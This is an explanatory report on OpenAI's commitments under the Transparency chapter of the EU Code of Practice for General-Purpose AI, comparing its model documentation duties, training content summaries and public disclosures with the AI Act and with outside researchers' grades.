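# OpenAI and the Transparency Chapter of the EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI

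## What OpenAI signed and what the Transparency chapter requires

The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI is voluntary and helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). It covers models that can do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their own products, such as the GPT models of the American company OpenAI. Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code over about a year, with more than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society and the member states, according to a question-and-answer page by the European Commission, the EU's executive. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, and OpenAI has signed it.

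The Code has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few providers whose models carry "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, the usual measure of training compute). Under the Transparency chapter, a signatory keeps a written record of each model. It shares specified parts with the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers, and with companies that build or intend to build the model into their own AI systems ("downstream providers"). Most of the record stays confidential.

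### OpenAI's decision to sign

OpenAI announced on 11 July 2025, a day after the Code was published, that it intended to sign. It was the second leading AI company to do so, after France's Mistral AI, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). In its announcement, *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI said it would sign only if the AI Board, on which the member states sit, approved the current version in its upcoming adequacy assessment.

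OpenAI gave partly commercial reasons for signing. It described the Code as a framework for complying with the AI Act, and in the same post launched a European programme of data centres, school projects and start-up funds. It complained that regulation had too often taken "the limelight" in Europe and wanted compliance to be as simple as possible for smaller firms. It also argued that signing would reinforce its existing work, including its system cards (the reports it publishes with major models, mostly on safety tests and risks), its public hub of safety evaluation results and its Preparedness Framework for severe risks. OpenAI did not mention in the post the record-keeping that the Transparency chapter involves, or what companies building on its models would receive.

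The condition was met on 1 August 2025, when the Commission confirmed the Code as a compliance tool and published a first list of signatories that included OpenAI (MLex, *AI Act's code of practice as official compliance tool confirmed*, 2025). The current list, in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, includes OpenAI among 21 companies, with no limitation beside its name. The only partial signatory, Elon Musk's xAI, is listed separately because it signed just the Safety and Security chapter. OpenAI has therefore signed all three chapters, including Transparency.

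### Commitment 1, measure by measure

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* contains a single commitment, "Documentation", divided into three measures. Oliver and Bommasani wrote it as chair and vice-chair of the responsible working group.

Under Measure 1.1, a signatory placing a model on the market "will have documented at least all the information" in the Model Documentation Form, a template in the chapter's appendix. Placing a model on the market means first making it available in the Union, under the definition reprinted in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The record must therefore exist by the day of the EU launch, even if nobody has requested it. A signatory may keep the information in another format, such as an internal database, but must record every item on the form.

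The signatory must also update the documentation when relevant facts change, including when the model is updated, and keep earlier versions of the documentation until 10 years after the model went on the market. One document can cover several public versions of a model, since the entry for the model's name includes a list of them. If a company becomes a provider by modifying someone else's model, the commitment covers only the modification.

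Measure 1.2 covers access to documentation. It requires a signatory to publish only contact information, normally on its website, that the AI Office and downstream providers can use to request documentation. The measure's other disclosures go to particular recipients.

The AI Office receives documents only when it formally requests information under Article 91 of the AI Act or acts for a national authority. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, and it may cover only those items of the form that are strictly necessary for the task. The signatory then supplies the most up-to-date version within the period set in the request. The AI Office can also demand information beyond the form if its tasks make that necessary. National competent authorities, the regulators of the member states, go through the AI Office, typically for a high-risk AI system (a heavily regulated category that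 includes remote biometric identification) that one company has built on another company's model.

Downstream providers have a stronger position on paper. According to the introduction to the form, signatories should make the items meant for these providers available "proactively". But Measure 1.2 has signatories publish contact details so that downstream providers can "request access" to the same information. A signatory could plausibly argue that it complies if the documents are ready and customers need only ask for them, while a customer could answer that "proactively" means without being asked.

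A downstream provider may also request information beyond the standard items. As a signatory, OpenAI commits to answering within a reasonable time, and no later than 14 days after the request unless circumstances are exceptional. The provider is entitled only to what it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations for its own integration and to meet its own duties under the AI Act, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

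The public also has no right to see the documentation under the chapter. Signatories "are encouraged to consider" whether they can disclose it in whole or in part, so a company that considers disclosure and publishes nothing still complies.

Measure 1.3 requires signatories to control the quality and integrity of the documented information, protect it from unintended alteration, and retain it as evidence of compliance. The chapter encourages them to follow established protocols and technical standards, without naming any.

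### The form and its three columns

Each entry in the form has three tick boxes, for the AI Office, the national authorities and downstream providers. The ticks determine who may receive an item and, for several numbers, how precise a figure each recipient gets. Suppose, for example, that a model has 73 billion parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), and that its provider trained it for 80 days on 54 trillion tokens (fragments of text), using 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

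| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 7.3 × 10¹⁰ | 50 to 100 billion | 50 to 100 billion |
| Training compute | 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations | order of magnitude: 10²⁵ | nothing |
| Amount of training data | 5.4 × 10¹³ tokens | 5 × 10¹³ tokens | nothing |
| Training time | 80 days, plus time by type of chip | 1 to 3 months | nothing |
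| Energy used for training | megawatt-hours, two significant figures | the same | nothing |
| Types of data source | yes | yes | yes |
| How the provider obtained and selected the data | yes | yes | nothing |
| How the provider cleaned and processed the data | yes | yes | yes |
| Maximum input size | yes | nothing | yes |
| Hardware and software needed to use the model | nothing | nothing | yes |

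The AI Office receives nearly all the information, and in the most detail, with parameters, training compute and data given to at least two significant figures. National authorities get less detail on most of the same subjects, but they get the full energy figure. The form also has an entry for the computation a model uses when it runs, as a proxy for the energy needed to run it. That entry also goes only to the AI Office and national authorities.

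Downstream providers receive what they need to connect to the model and use it lawfully, including its release date, the acceptable use policy, the intended uses and the kinds of system that can or should not incorporate it. On training data, they get ticked boxes (web crawling, user data, publicly available datasets, private datasets from third parties, synthetic data and so on) and a general account of how the provider processed the data. A customer could learn that the training data included user data, but not how much, or what the provider did to detect illegal content or bias. Some items meant only for downstream providers may also contain little information in practice. For example, when a model is offered through an API, the online interface other software uses to call it, the form's instructions give "N/A" as the right answer on hardware.

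*Annex XII*, from the online copy of the AI Act kept by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, lists the minimum information that downstream providers must receive. The list includes "the architecture and number of parameters" and doesn't mention ranges. In the form, the drafters divided the parameter count into eight brackets, the highest of which is "more than one trillion", so the form reveals little about the size of a very large model. They presumably justified using ranges because the AI Act makes the duty to downstream providers subject to the protection of trade secrets.

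The documentation is short. The recommended lengths of its written entries add up to about 3,000 words, including 20 for the model's architecture and 400 for the training process. Anyone who receives any part of it must keep it confidential under Article 78 of the AI Act.

### Three duties that are easily confused

The Model Documentation implements two points of the law. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires providers to keep technical documentation that the authorities can request (paragraph 1(a)) and to make information available to downstream providers (paragraph 1(b)). The Transparency chapter covers only these two points.

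Paragraph 1(d) separately requires providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train the model. This summary follows a template from the AI Office rather than the Model Documentation Form. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its parameters public are exempt from points (a) and (b), unless the model carries systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary.

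If OpenAI published a poor summary of its training data, or none, it might be in breach of the AI Act, but that alone would not break the Transparency chapter. A good summary would also be no evidence that the confidential record required by the chapter exists. People confuse the public summary with the chapter's documentation form because the two overlap. The form borrows its definitions of data sources from the summary's template, and a provider can leave out of the form how it obtained the rights to third-party data if the summary already covers this. The European Commission itself has described the Code as dealing with "transparency of the input training data".

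The third duty, from the Safety and Security chapter, applies only to models with systemic risk. Under Measure 10.1, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, signatories must document in detail the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, their evaluations and results, and their safety mitigations. They must keep these records for at least 10 years and supply them to the AI Office on request. The 20 words on architecture that satisfy the Transparency form would hardly be detailed enough for this measure. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their risk frameworks and model reports where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

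The Transparency form has no entry for the results of safety evaluations, which are the main content of OpenAI's system cards. A long and candid system card may therefore reveal a good deal about OpenAI's conduct under the Safety and Security chapter but omit most of what the Transparency form requires.

### What a signature is worth in law

OpenAI's duty to document its models comes from Article 53 of the AI Act, not from signing the Code. Article 53 applies to every provider of general-purpose models on the EU market, subject to the open-source exemption, and the European Commission's position is that the Code adds no obligations. A signatory may withdraw at any time, according to a Commission FAQ on signing, but it would still owe the same documentation under the Act.

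Signing the Code changes how a company proves its compliance. For signatories, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code. A provider that has not signed must show by other adequate means that it complies with the law. The Commission expects such a provider to explain how its measures meet the legal requirements, for instance by comparing them with those in the Code, and warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information.

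Following the Code does not give a company a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators would assume that it complies with the law. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that it does, but Article 53(4) reserves the presumption for European harmonised standards, formal technical standards that have yet to replace the Code in this field. Providers may rely on codes only "to demonstrate compliance". The Code's own objectives state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". In 2026 the EU legislature settled the point in a recital, an explanatory passage, of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which states that codes of this kind have "limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity. OpenAI's signature is thus evidence of what it undertook to do, and the Commission can still find that it has not done it.

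### The timetable and the 2026 amendments

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models placed on the EU market from that date. The Commission promised that, for the first year, the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith and work with them towards full compliance. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models placed on the market before 2 August 2025, so OpenAI does not yet have to meet the duties for its older models, even though it has signed the Code.

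The regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement began, and left these arrangements almost unchanged. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists no amendments to Article 53, the two annexes that specify the documentation, or the 2027 deadline for older models. The regulation does rewrite Article 56(6), on how codes are approved. The Commission still assesses whether a code is adequate, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion, and publishes the result. But it can no longer approve a code by an implementing act, a binding decision that would have given the code general validity in the EU.

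The Omnibus's postponement of the main rules for high-risk AI systems may matter more in practice. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The main reason the Transparency chapter gives for national authorities to seek a model's documentation is to check such systems. Downstream providers might also press for more than the standard items, partly to comply with the same rules. Until those dates, both groups will probably have less reason to test whether OpenAI's documentation meets their needs.

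## What OpenAI has published about its models

### How to request the documentation

A company can request "EU AI Act model documentation" for an OpenAI model through a web form, *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry*. The form also accepts complaints that OpenAI has broken the Code's Copyright chapter. Anyone can fill it in, though not everyone is entitled to the documents. OpenAI links to the form from *EU AI Act*, a Help Center page for customers. On that page, OpenAI promises to "acknowledge and review" what people send, but it does not describe the documents, give a deadline, or mention the Code's 14-day limit for supplementary requests.

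With this form, OpenAI now meets the requirement in Measure 1.2 to publish contact details, but it is harder to establish whether it did so on time. The measure applies as soon as a model goes on the EU market, and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the AI Act's duties took effect.

Archived copies of the Help Center page cover only the later part of this period. On 3 June 2026 the page had a few links and an e-mail address for "general inquiries related to the AI Act", and OpenAI had last edited it 12 days earlier. By 26 June OpenAI had added a passage on its training content summaries, but the e-mail address was still the only contact the page gave. By 31 July, two days before the Commission gained the power to fine providers, OpenAI had published a much longer version with the form instead of the address. The new text contained a leftover drafting note, "link to updated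 blog post", so OpenAI probably finished it in a hurry.

It is unclear when OpenAI first published the page, or whether it gave contact details elsewhere before then. An address for general questions about the AI Act arguably satisfies Measure 1.2, which does not prescribe a format. If the address was online in August 2025, OpenAI complied from the start. If it first appeared in spring 2026, OpenAI was late for GPT-5 and several later models, though still within the AI Office's good-faith first year.

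### What OpenAI says about its documentation

OpenAI has known since at least 2024 that it would have to write this documentation. *A Primer on the EU AI Act*, which the company published two days before the Act entered into force, lists technical documentation for the AI Office and documentation for companies that build on its models among OpenAI's coming obligations. OpenAI said it would "continue to prepare technical documentation" for these companies in the following months. A year later it added a note about signing the Code, which mentions only the system cards and technical documentation that it had "long published" with major releases.

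OpenAI returned to the subject on 31 July 2026 in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*. It wrote that it had strengthened its approach to safety, security, transparency and provenance "in line with the EU framework". The post mentions "model documentation" only once, near the end, as the first item in a list of practical resources for customers and developers. The part headed "Advancing transparency and trust" concerns a different code, on the transparency of AI-generated content, and deals with watermarks and labels. On the general-purpose code, OpenAI wrote mostly about safety testing and its frameworks for severe risks, including a Frontier Governance Framework that belongs with the Safety and Security chapter.

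"Model documentation" in the post could mean OpenAI's ordinary technical pages for developers, which are public. The Help Center's wording, "relevant EU AI Act model documentation", is more specific. Customers have to request this documentation, so the phrase presumably refers to documents that OpenAI prepared for Article 53. OpenAI has therefore publicly claimed that such documents exist, though the only evidence is its own statement. It has not said which models they cover or whether it uses the Model Documentation Form.

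OpenAI does not appear to have published a completed form for any of its models, or any other document written for downstream providers under the chapter. The Code does not require publication, so this is not a breach, but it means outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI had the documentation ready when each model went on the market.

### When the training content summaries appeared

For some models, OpenAI publishes the training content summary, which the AI Act requires separately from the Transparency chapter's documentation. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) dates from 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty to publish a summary took effect. In the template's instructions, the Commission tells providers to complete it before they place a model on the EU market.

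OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2*, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (all 2026) each give the model's release date and the date of the summary. The dates for GPT-5.6 Luna come from *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026), one of a series of assessments by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin.

| Model | Release in the EU | Date of the summary | Gap |
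|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 30 July 2026 | 231 days after release |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 26 June 2026 (current version: 29 July 2026) | 64 days after release (current version: 97) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 14 days after release |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 1 day before release |

OpenAI seems to have reissued its summary for GPT-5.5. AIAL's *GPT-5.5* (2026) records a version dated 26 June, but the current one is dated 29 July. OpenAI labelled the July document "v1" and did not link to the earlier one, although the template has a field for previous versions.

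The summary for GPT-5.2 is also marked "v1" and may also have replaced an earlier version, in which case the delay was shorter than 231 days. The Help Center page did not mention training summaries on 3 June 2026, almost six months after the model's release, so the delay was probably still at least that long, though OpenAI could have published a summary elsewhere.

The first three models in the table all went on the market after the duty took effect, so OpenAI published their summaries late, although the Commission could not yet impose fines. The delays shrank as enforcement approached. GPT-6 Astra came out a month after enforcement began, and its summary was on time if OpenAI posted it on the date shown on the document.

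Three more OpenAI models have summaries, according to the undated list in AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*: GPT-5.4 Nano and the image models GPT Images 2.0 and ChatGPT Images 2.5 Flare. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes both Flare and a sister model, Sunburst, which is not on AIAL's list.

OpenAI does not always make clear which models a summary covers. It writes that the information on GPT-6 Astra's data also applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", but does not define what counts as a subsequent release. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, groups GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna. A reader cannot tell from the summary whether OpenAI trained those three on the same data.

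### What the GPT-6 Astra summary contains

The GPT-6 Astra summary is seven pages long and consists mostly of ticked boxes and short general answers. The template offers three size ranges for each kind of content, and OpenAI ticked the highest for all four: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than 1 billion images, and more than 1 million hours each of audio and video. These ranges have no upper limit, so they give little indication of how much the data grew from one model to the next. OpenAI ticked the same ranges for GPT-5.5, and for GPT-5.2 only the video figure was lower, at between 10,000 and 1 million hours. The audio and video totals include material that OpenAI used as transcripts, captions or metadata, and the finished model accepts only text and images.

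OpenAI names one public dataset, Common Crawl, which is a nonprofit's free archive of web pages. OpenAI does not say which editions it used. It describes the other public datasets only by type, such as reference works, source code, images paired with text, and speech recordings with transcripts.

The company also collects web pages itself with a crawler called GPTBot. It says it designed GPTBot not to bypass paywalls, captchas or passwords, and to obey robots.txt, a file website owners can use to tell crawlers to stay away. OpenAI also uses the US Trade Representative's list of notorious piracy sites to help decide which domains to exclude. It gives categories for the most relevant sites, including research and patent repositories, government resources and document-sharing services, but no domain names.

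OpenAI gives the collection period for crawled data as "approximately March 2013 – May 2026", although the company was founded in December 2015. In the summaries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the period begins in 2018. OpenAI may have included pages that another organisation crawled, or the 2013 date may be a mistake.

When asked whether it had concluded commercial licensing agreements with rightsholders, OpenAI ticked "other" rather than "yes" or "no". It explained that it enters into "broad partnerships", which may include the right to show a partner's content to users, access to non-public material such as archives, or both. It added that it does not pursue partnerships solely for access to publicly available data. Readers cannot tell from this answer whether OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on licensed material. OpenAI also confirmed that it had obtained private datasets of text, images, video and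 audio from other third parties, which it described only as "spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts".

OpenAI answered "no" on whether it trained GPT-6 Astra on user interactions with that model, presumably because the public could not use it yet, and "yes" for interactions with its other products. It named ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, and wrote that it "may use" interactions with them for training, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs. People who used ChatGPT before the release can therefore learn that their conversations may have been used to train the model, but not how much of the training data came from users.

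OpenAI also trained the model on synthetic data, which is content generated by AI models. It lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the sources, along with specialised internal and third-party models that it does not name. OpenAI was already training on output from earlier models for GPT-5.2, for which it listed GPT-5, its o-series models and the GPT-4 family. The last category in the GPT-6 Astra summary is data that OpenAI and its contractors created for particular tasks, some of it with help from experienced professionals.

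Some of the data dates from as late as 6 August 2026, four weeks before the release. OpenAI gives developers a "knowledge cutoff" of 30 April 2026, the date up to which they can expect the model to know about the world. Both dates can be right, since material that OpenAI creates late in training may contain little news.

The summaries for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ mainly in the model names, the dates, the list of models that produced synthetic data and the size range for video. Nearly everything else is word for word the same. This repeated text is poor evidence that OpenAI's methods stayed the same over nine months, though they may have. Some of the wording also commits OpenAI to little. For example, OpenAI writes that its measures against illegal content "may include" automated filtering, keyword rules and classifiers, so a reader cannot tell which of them it applied to a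 given model.

### How the public information compares with the form

The other public information about how OpenAI built GPT-6 Astra comes mainly from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and developer pages, especially the specification page, *GPT-6 Astra*. The table compares these documents and the training content summary with the main fields of the Model Documentation Form. "No figure" means that OpenAI gives none in the summary, on the developer pages or in the system card's section on data and training.

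| Field | What the form requires | What is public about GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | about 20 words | a "reasoning model", with nothing on its structure |
| Number of parameters | at least two significant figures for the AI Office, a range for others | no figure |
| Training process | about 400 words | about 110 words, including those on data |
| Amount of training data | at least two significant figures for the AI Office | more than 10 trillion tokens of text |
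| Training compute | at least two significant figures for the AI Office | no figure |
| Training time | number of days for the AI Office | no figure |
| Energy used for training | megawatt-hours, two significant figures | no figure |
| Types of data source | ticked boxes | ticked boxes in the training content summary |
| Maximum input size | a figure | 922,000 tokens |
| Intended uses | a description | complex reasoning, coding, computer use, research and document creation |

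Even where a figure is public, it is much less precise than what the AI Office can request. "More than 10 trillion tokens" would be correct for a model trained on 11 trillion tokens or on 90 trillion, whereas the Office can request a number such as 1.1 × 10¹³ or 9.0 × 10¹³.

There is no public parameter count or architecture description to compare. An independent catalogue of AI models lists both as "undisclosed" in its entry *GPT-6 Astra*. In *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, the education company DeepLearning.AI reported that OpenAI had also "revealed little" about how it built the previous generation, the GPT-5.6 models, but had described their safeguards in detail. It said this was OpenAI's usual practice.

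The system card follows the same pattern. It has long sections on jailbreaks, cybersecurity and the protection of minors, but its passage on training would fit almost any recent OpenAI model. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra on "diverse datasets", filtered them, and used reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful results) to teach the model to reason before it answers. The GPT-5.6 card also listed the broad sources of the data: the public internet, third-party partners, and users, trainers and researchers. OpenAI left that sentence out of the GPT-6 Astra card, so readers now have to look for the sources in the training content summary, which describes them in more detail.

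OpenAI keeps the system card up to date. The card's change log has six entries for September 2026, including corrected test results and new appendices on related models. The Code requires similar upkeep of the confidential record. OpenAI's habit of recording changes publicly makes it somewhat more plausible that it also does so in private, though the log is not direct evidence about the confidential record.

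Downstream providers can already read most of what the form would give them, often in more detail. The specification page lists the model's input and output types, its context window of 1,050,000 tokens, and the endpoints and tools it supports. In the developer guide, OpenAI also describes behaviour that could cause problems in a product. For example, GPT-6 Astra may stop to ask a question when a user expects it to continue, and it may pause if instructions in a file are unclear or conflicting. OpenAI also warns in the guide that the model's "Fast mode" does not support keeping data in the EU. Article 53(1)(b) is meant to secure this kind of information, and OpenAI publishes it without being asked.

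A request would mainly give such a company a short description of the architecture and a range for the number of parameters. The AI Office would gain much more, since the public documents leave out compute, energy, training time and the exact amount of data. OpenAI must have at least rough totals for its data, because it needed them to choose the size ranges in the summary. A rough total is enough to place the text above 10 trillion tokens, but the form requires a more exact one.

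## How outside researchers judged OpenAI's disclosures

Researchers outside OpenAI and the authorities cannot see OpenAI's Model Documentation, so they have judged the company by what it publishes. They have looked mainly at its training content summaries, which are required by the AI Act itself rather than the Transparency chapter. A broader index also scores the company's openness about its models.

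### The first year, without a summary

According to the article *OpenAI's EU AI Act Statement Skips Training Data* (2026), the news site Euractiv reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 appeared to lack both a training content summary and a copyright policy. The article is less reliable on other points. It places the summary in the Code's Copyright chapter, and it says OpenAI still had no summary at the end of July 2026, although AIAL had graded GPT-5.5's summary on 9 July.

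Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller made a fuller comparison in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece for the European digital policy think tank Open Future. They found a single sentence on GPT-5's training data, in the system card, which listed the same broad sources that OpenAI later listed for GPT-5.6. Google's passage on Gemini 3 and Mistral's on its 3-series models were also short but slightly more informative. Both companies mentioned synthetic data, Google distinguished ready-made public datasets from pages collected by crawlers, and Mistral named products that supplied user data. Warso and Keller concluded that none of the three companies came close to providing the detail that the Commission's template requires.

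Their criticism of OpenAI under the Act was sound, but they also argued, wrongly, that the companies had committed themselves to the summary by signing the Code. If that were true, OpenAI would have broken the Code as well as the Act when it released GPT-5 without a summary. The Transparency chapter does not cover the summary. In its FAQ on the template, the European Commission describes the Code as addressing "other obligations", such as the copyright policy, and calls the template and its explanatory notice the "sole guidance" for the summaries.

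In January 2026, OpenAI told Euractiv that it was working on understanding the requirements, according to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) by Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz. Google gave a similar answer. By then the template had been public for almost six months, and several much smaller developers had completed it. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), by the same researchers, reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI still had no summaries. The researchers suspected the companies of exploiting the year in which the Commission could not yet enforce the duty.

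### How the researchers grade a summary

Blankvoort and Pandit work at AIAL, and Gahntz works at Mozilla, which funded the study. To let anyone compare summaries across companies, they divided the template into 242 small questions, or "metrics", such as whether the provider gives its name and whether it gives contact details. The largest groups cover general information (54 metrics) and crawled data (46). A further 30 concern the document itself, including how easily readers can find it.

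An evaluator gives each metric 1 point if the information is sufficient, half a point if it is partly sufficient, and 0 if it is absent or unclear, then multiplies the points by a weight for the question's importance. Each metric belongs to one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency score, which measures how fully and clearly a provider discloses its data. Accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness score, which measures whether someone such as a copyright holder could find the information and act on it.

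Two choices in the method affect how much readers can conclude from a grade. First, Blankvoort and colleagues count optional fields as mandatory to reward providers that volunteer more than the minimum, so a company can lose points for omitting something the Commission does not require. Second, they leave out questions that do not apply, so a developer that has never crawled the web is graded on fewer difficult questions.

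The evaluators did not score independently. One graded each summary and the two then checked the result together, which may be why they recorded no disagreements. The researchers acknowledge that they had not tested the method with providers, rightsholders or the AI Office.

In January 2026, the researchers found only five documents to assess. The summary for Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, did best, with 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness. Three others, from Hugging Face, SpeakLeash and Bria AI, scored above 80% for transparency. Microsoft's document for Phi-4, which the company had not labelled as a summary under the AI Act, scored 33.3% for transparency and 24.5% for usefulness.

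### OpenAI's grades

AIAL has since found 80 summaries and graded 64. All six OpenAI summaries it graded received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

| Provider | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A+ and A | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | A and B+ | A+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C |
| Anthropic | 8 | C+ for one, C for seven | D+ |

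OpenAI is level with Google on transparency and slightly ahead of Mistral and most of Anthropic's summaries. On usefulness, it is level with Anthropic and behind Google and Mistral. These differences are small, and the gap between all four companies and the best small developers is much larger.

The small developers had an easier task in some respects. For example, most of the questions about private, crawled and user data did not apply to Apertus. Bielik, a model from the Polish project SpeakLeash, is a fairer comparison because its summary covers crawled data. On that part of the template, Bielik scored 83.8% for transparency and 51.5% for usefulness, while GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and 24.1%.

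Overall, GPT-5.5 scored 67.59% for transparency and 47.52% for usefulness. According to AIAL, OpenAI followed the structure of the template and lost points mainly by giving "high-level information where more detailed information is encouraged". Its scores varied widely between subjects:

| Part of the GPT-5.5 summary | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 50.2% | 7.7% |
| Private datasets | 34.7% | 100% |
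| Crawled data | 73.1% | 24.1% |
| User data | 74.1% | 50.0% |
| Synthetic and other data | 92.7% | 70.7% |
| Data processing | 90.0% | 57.1% |

The study describes its totals as simple averages, but the published figures don match that description. GPT-5.5's eight section scores, including two for general information and the document itself, average about 71% and 58%, and the published totals are lower. The evaluators probably pooled the weighted metrics, so sections with more weight counted for more. The usefulness grade in particular depends on how much importance the researchers attach to public and crawled data.

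AIAL made some deductions for minor faults, such as a slightly incorrect date format and "superfluous information". Other deductions concern information that a rightsholder would need, such as the names of datasets and websites. AIAL gives GPT-5.5's publication date as 7 August 2025, which is the release date of GPT-5. GPT-5.6 Luna received almost the same scores, 67.76% and 47.52%, which is unsurprising because OpenAI reuses much of the text from one summary to the next.

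On 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, Euractiv featured this work in an article headlined "AI labs at odds with EU over half-hearted data disclosures", with comments from providers and the AI Office. In their own post, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the researchers more bluntly accused most providers of trying to "box-tick their way out" of their obligations. The grades alone cannot support that accusation, because the method penalises lawful omissions. Comparing the summaries directly with the Commission's instructions provides better evidence.

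### Where OpenAI falls short of the template

The European Commission calls the template a "common minimal baseline". Providers can give broad size ranges and need not identify individual works or the exact mix of sources. OpenAI's size ranges therefore follow the Commission's instructions, though they are uninformative. A comparison of those instructions with OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 shows that several of its other answers do not follow them.

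| Subject | What the Commission asks for | OpenAI's answer for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets | name and link for each one | "text from Common Crawl", with no link |
| Commercial licences with rightsholders | yes or no | "other" |
| Most relevant crawled domains | names of the top 10% by amount of content | categories of website |
| Models on the market that produced synthetic data | names, with links to their summaries where available | "including GPT-5.4", with no link |
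| Latest date of data collection | month and year | "some data collected no later than February 2026" |
| Place of publication | the company's website and every channel that distributes the model | a Help Center page on the AI Act |

The crawled domains matter most to rightsholders. A newspaper or photographer who wants to know whether OpenAI took material from a particular site needs the site's name, but "document-hosting and sharing services" could describe thousands. OpenAI does not name the websites it crawled, and when the AI Accountability Lab published its August post, it had found no provider that did.

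OpenAI's categories do not meet the template's requirement on any natural reading. Providers must list names in the form "example.com", and the Commission suggests a downloadable file for the purpose. In its FAQ, the Commission again describes a list of the top 10% of scraped domains. OpenAI's possible defence is that the Commission's explanatory notice describes this part of the template as a summary of the list in "summarised narrative form", which might seem to allow categories. MLex also reported confusion about the requirement in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*.

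Even a complete list would cover only pages that OpenAI crawled or had others crawl for it, because the template treats Common Crawl as a public dataset. For domains not on the list, the Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular site. OpenAI does not mention offering to do this in the GPT-5.5 summary.

The answer on public datasets may also be incomplete. A dataset counts as "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public datasets used for that type of content. OpenAI ticked text, images, audio and video, but named no large dataset for the last three. That can be correct only if it used at least 34 public datasets for each of those types, because with fewer, at least one would exceed 3%. Otherwise, OpenAI left out datasets it should have named.

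The summaries are also hard to find. OpenAI links to them from its Help Center page on the AI Act, but the Commission wants them alongside the model wherever the provider distributes it. AIAL found a link to the GPT-5.5 summary in only one place.

### Models without a summary

AIAL also lists 46 models that, on its preliminary analysis, require a summary but do not appear to have one. Four are from OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-OSS and the video model Sora 2. Google has 14 models on the list and Anthropic has six.

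OpenAI could reply that an existing summary already covers some of these models. The clause that extends the GPT-6 Astra summary to later releases also appears in the summaries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. If the summary for GPT-5.6 Luna contains the same clause, and Sol and Terra belong to Luna's lifecycle, OpenAI might not need separate documents for Sol and Terra.

The European Commission's explanatory notice supports part of this argument. A provider may use one summary for several models if the contents would be identical, but the summary must clearly specify each model it covers. If models share a base but differ in their later training data, the provider can publish a short summary of the additional data for each, with a link to the original. If the provider trains a released model further, it must update the summary every six months if the new data requires it, or sooner if the change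 is significant.

A general reference to future releases does not satisfy these conditions, since it names no models and OpenAI cannot know what data it will add later. If Luna, Sol and Terra have identical training data, OpenAI could fix this by adding Sol and Terra to Luna's summary. If their data differs, it must publish at least a short summary for each of the other two. OpenAI has not published enough about how the three models are related for outsiders to tell whether their data differs.

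The researchers accept some of this reasoning. In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab wrote that OpenAI might not owe a separate summary for Sol if Luna was its base model. But the Lab planned to treat such models as separate in future, partly because it thinks both carry systemic risk. The Commission's notice gives little support for separating them on that basis, since the conditions for sharing a summary do not depend on systemic risk.

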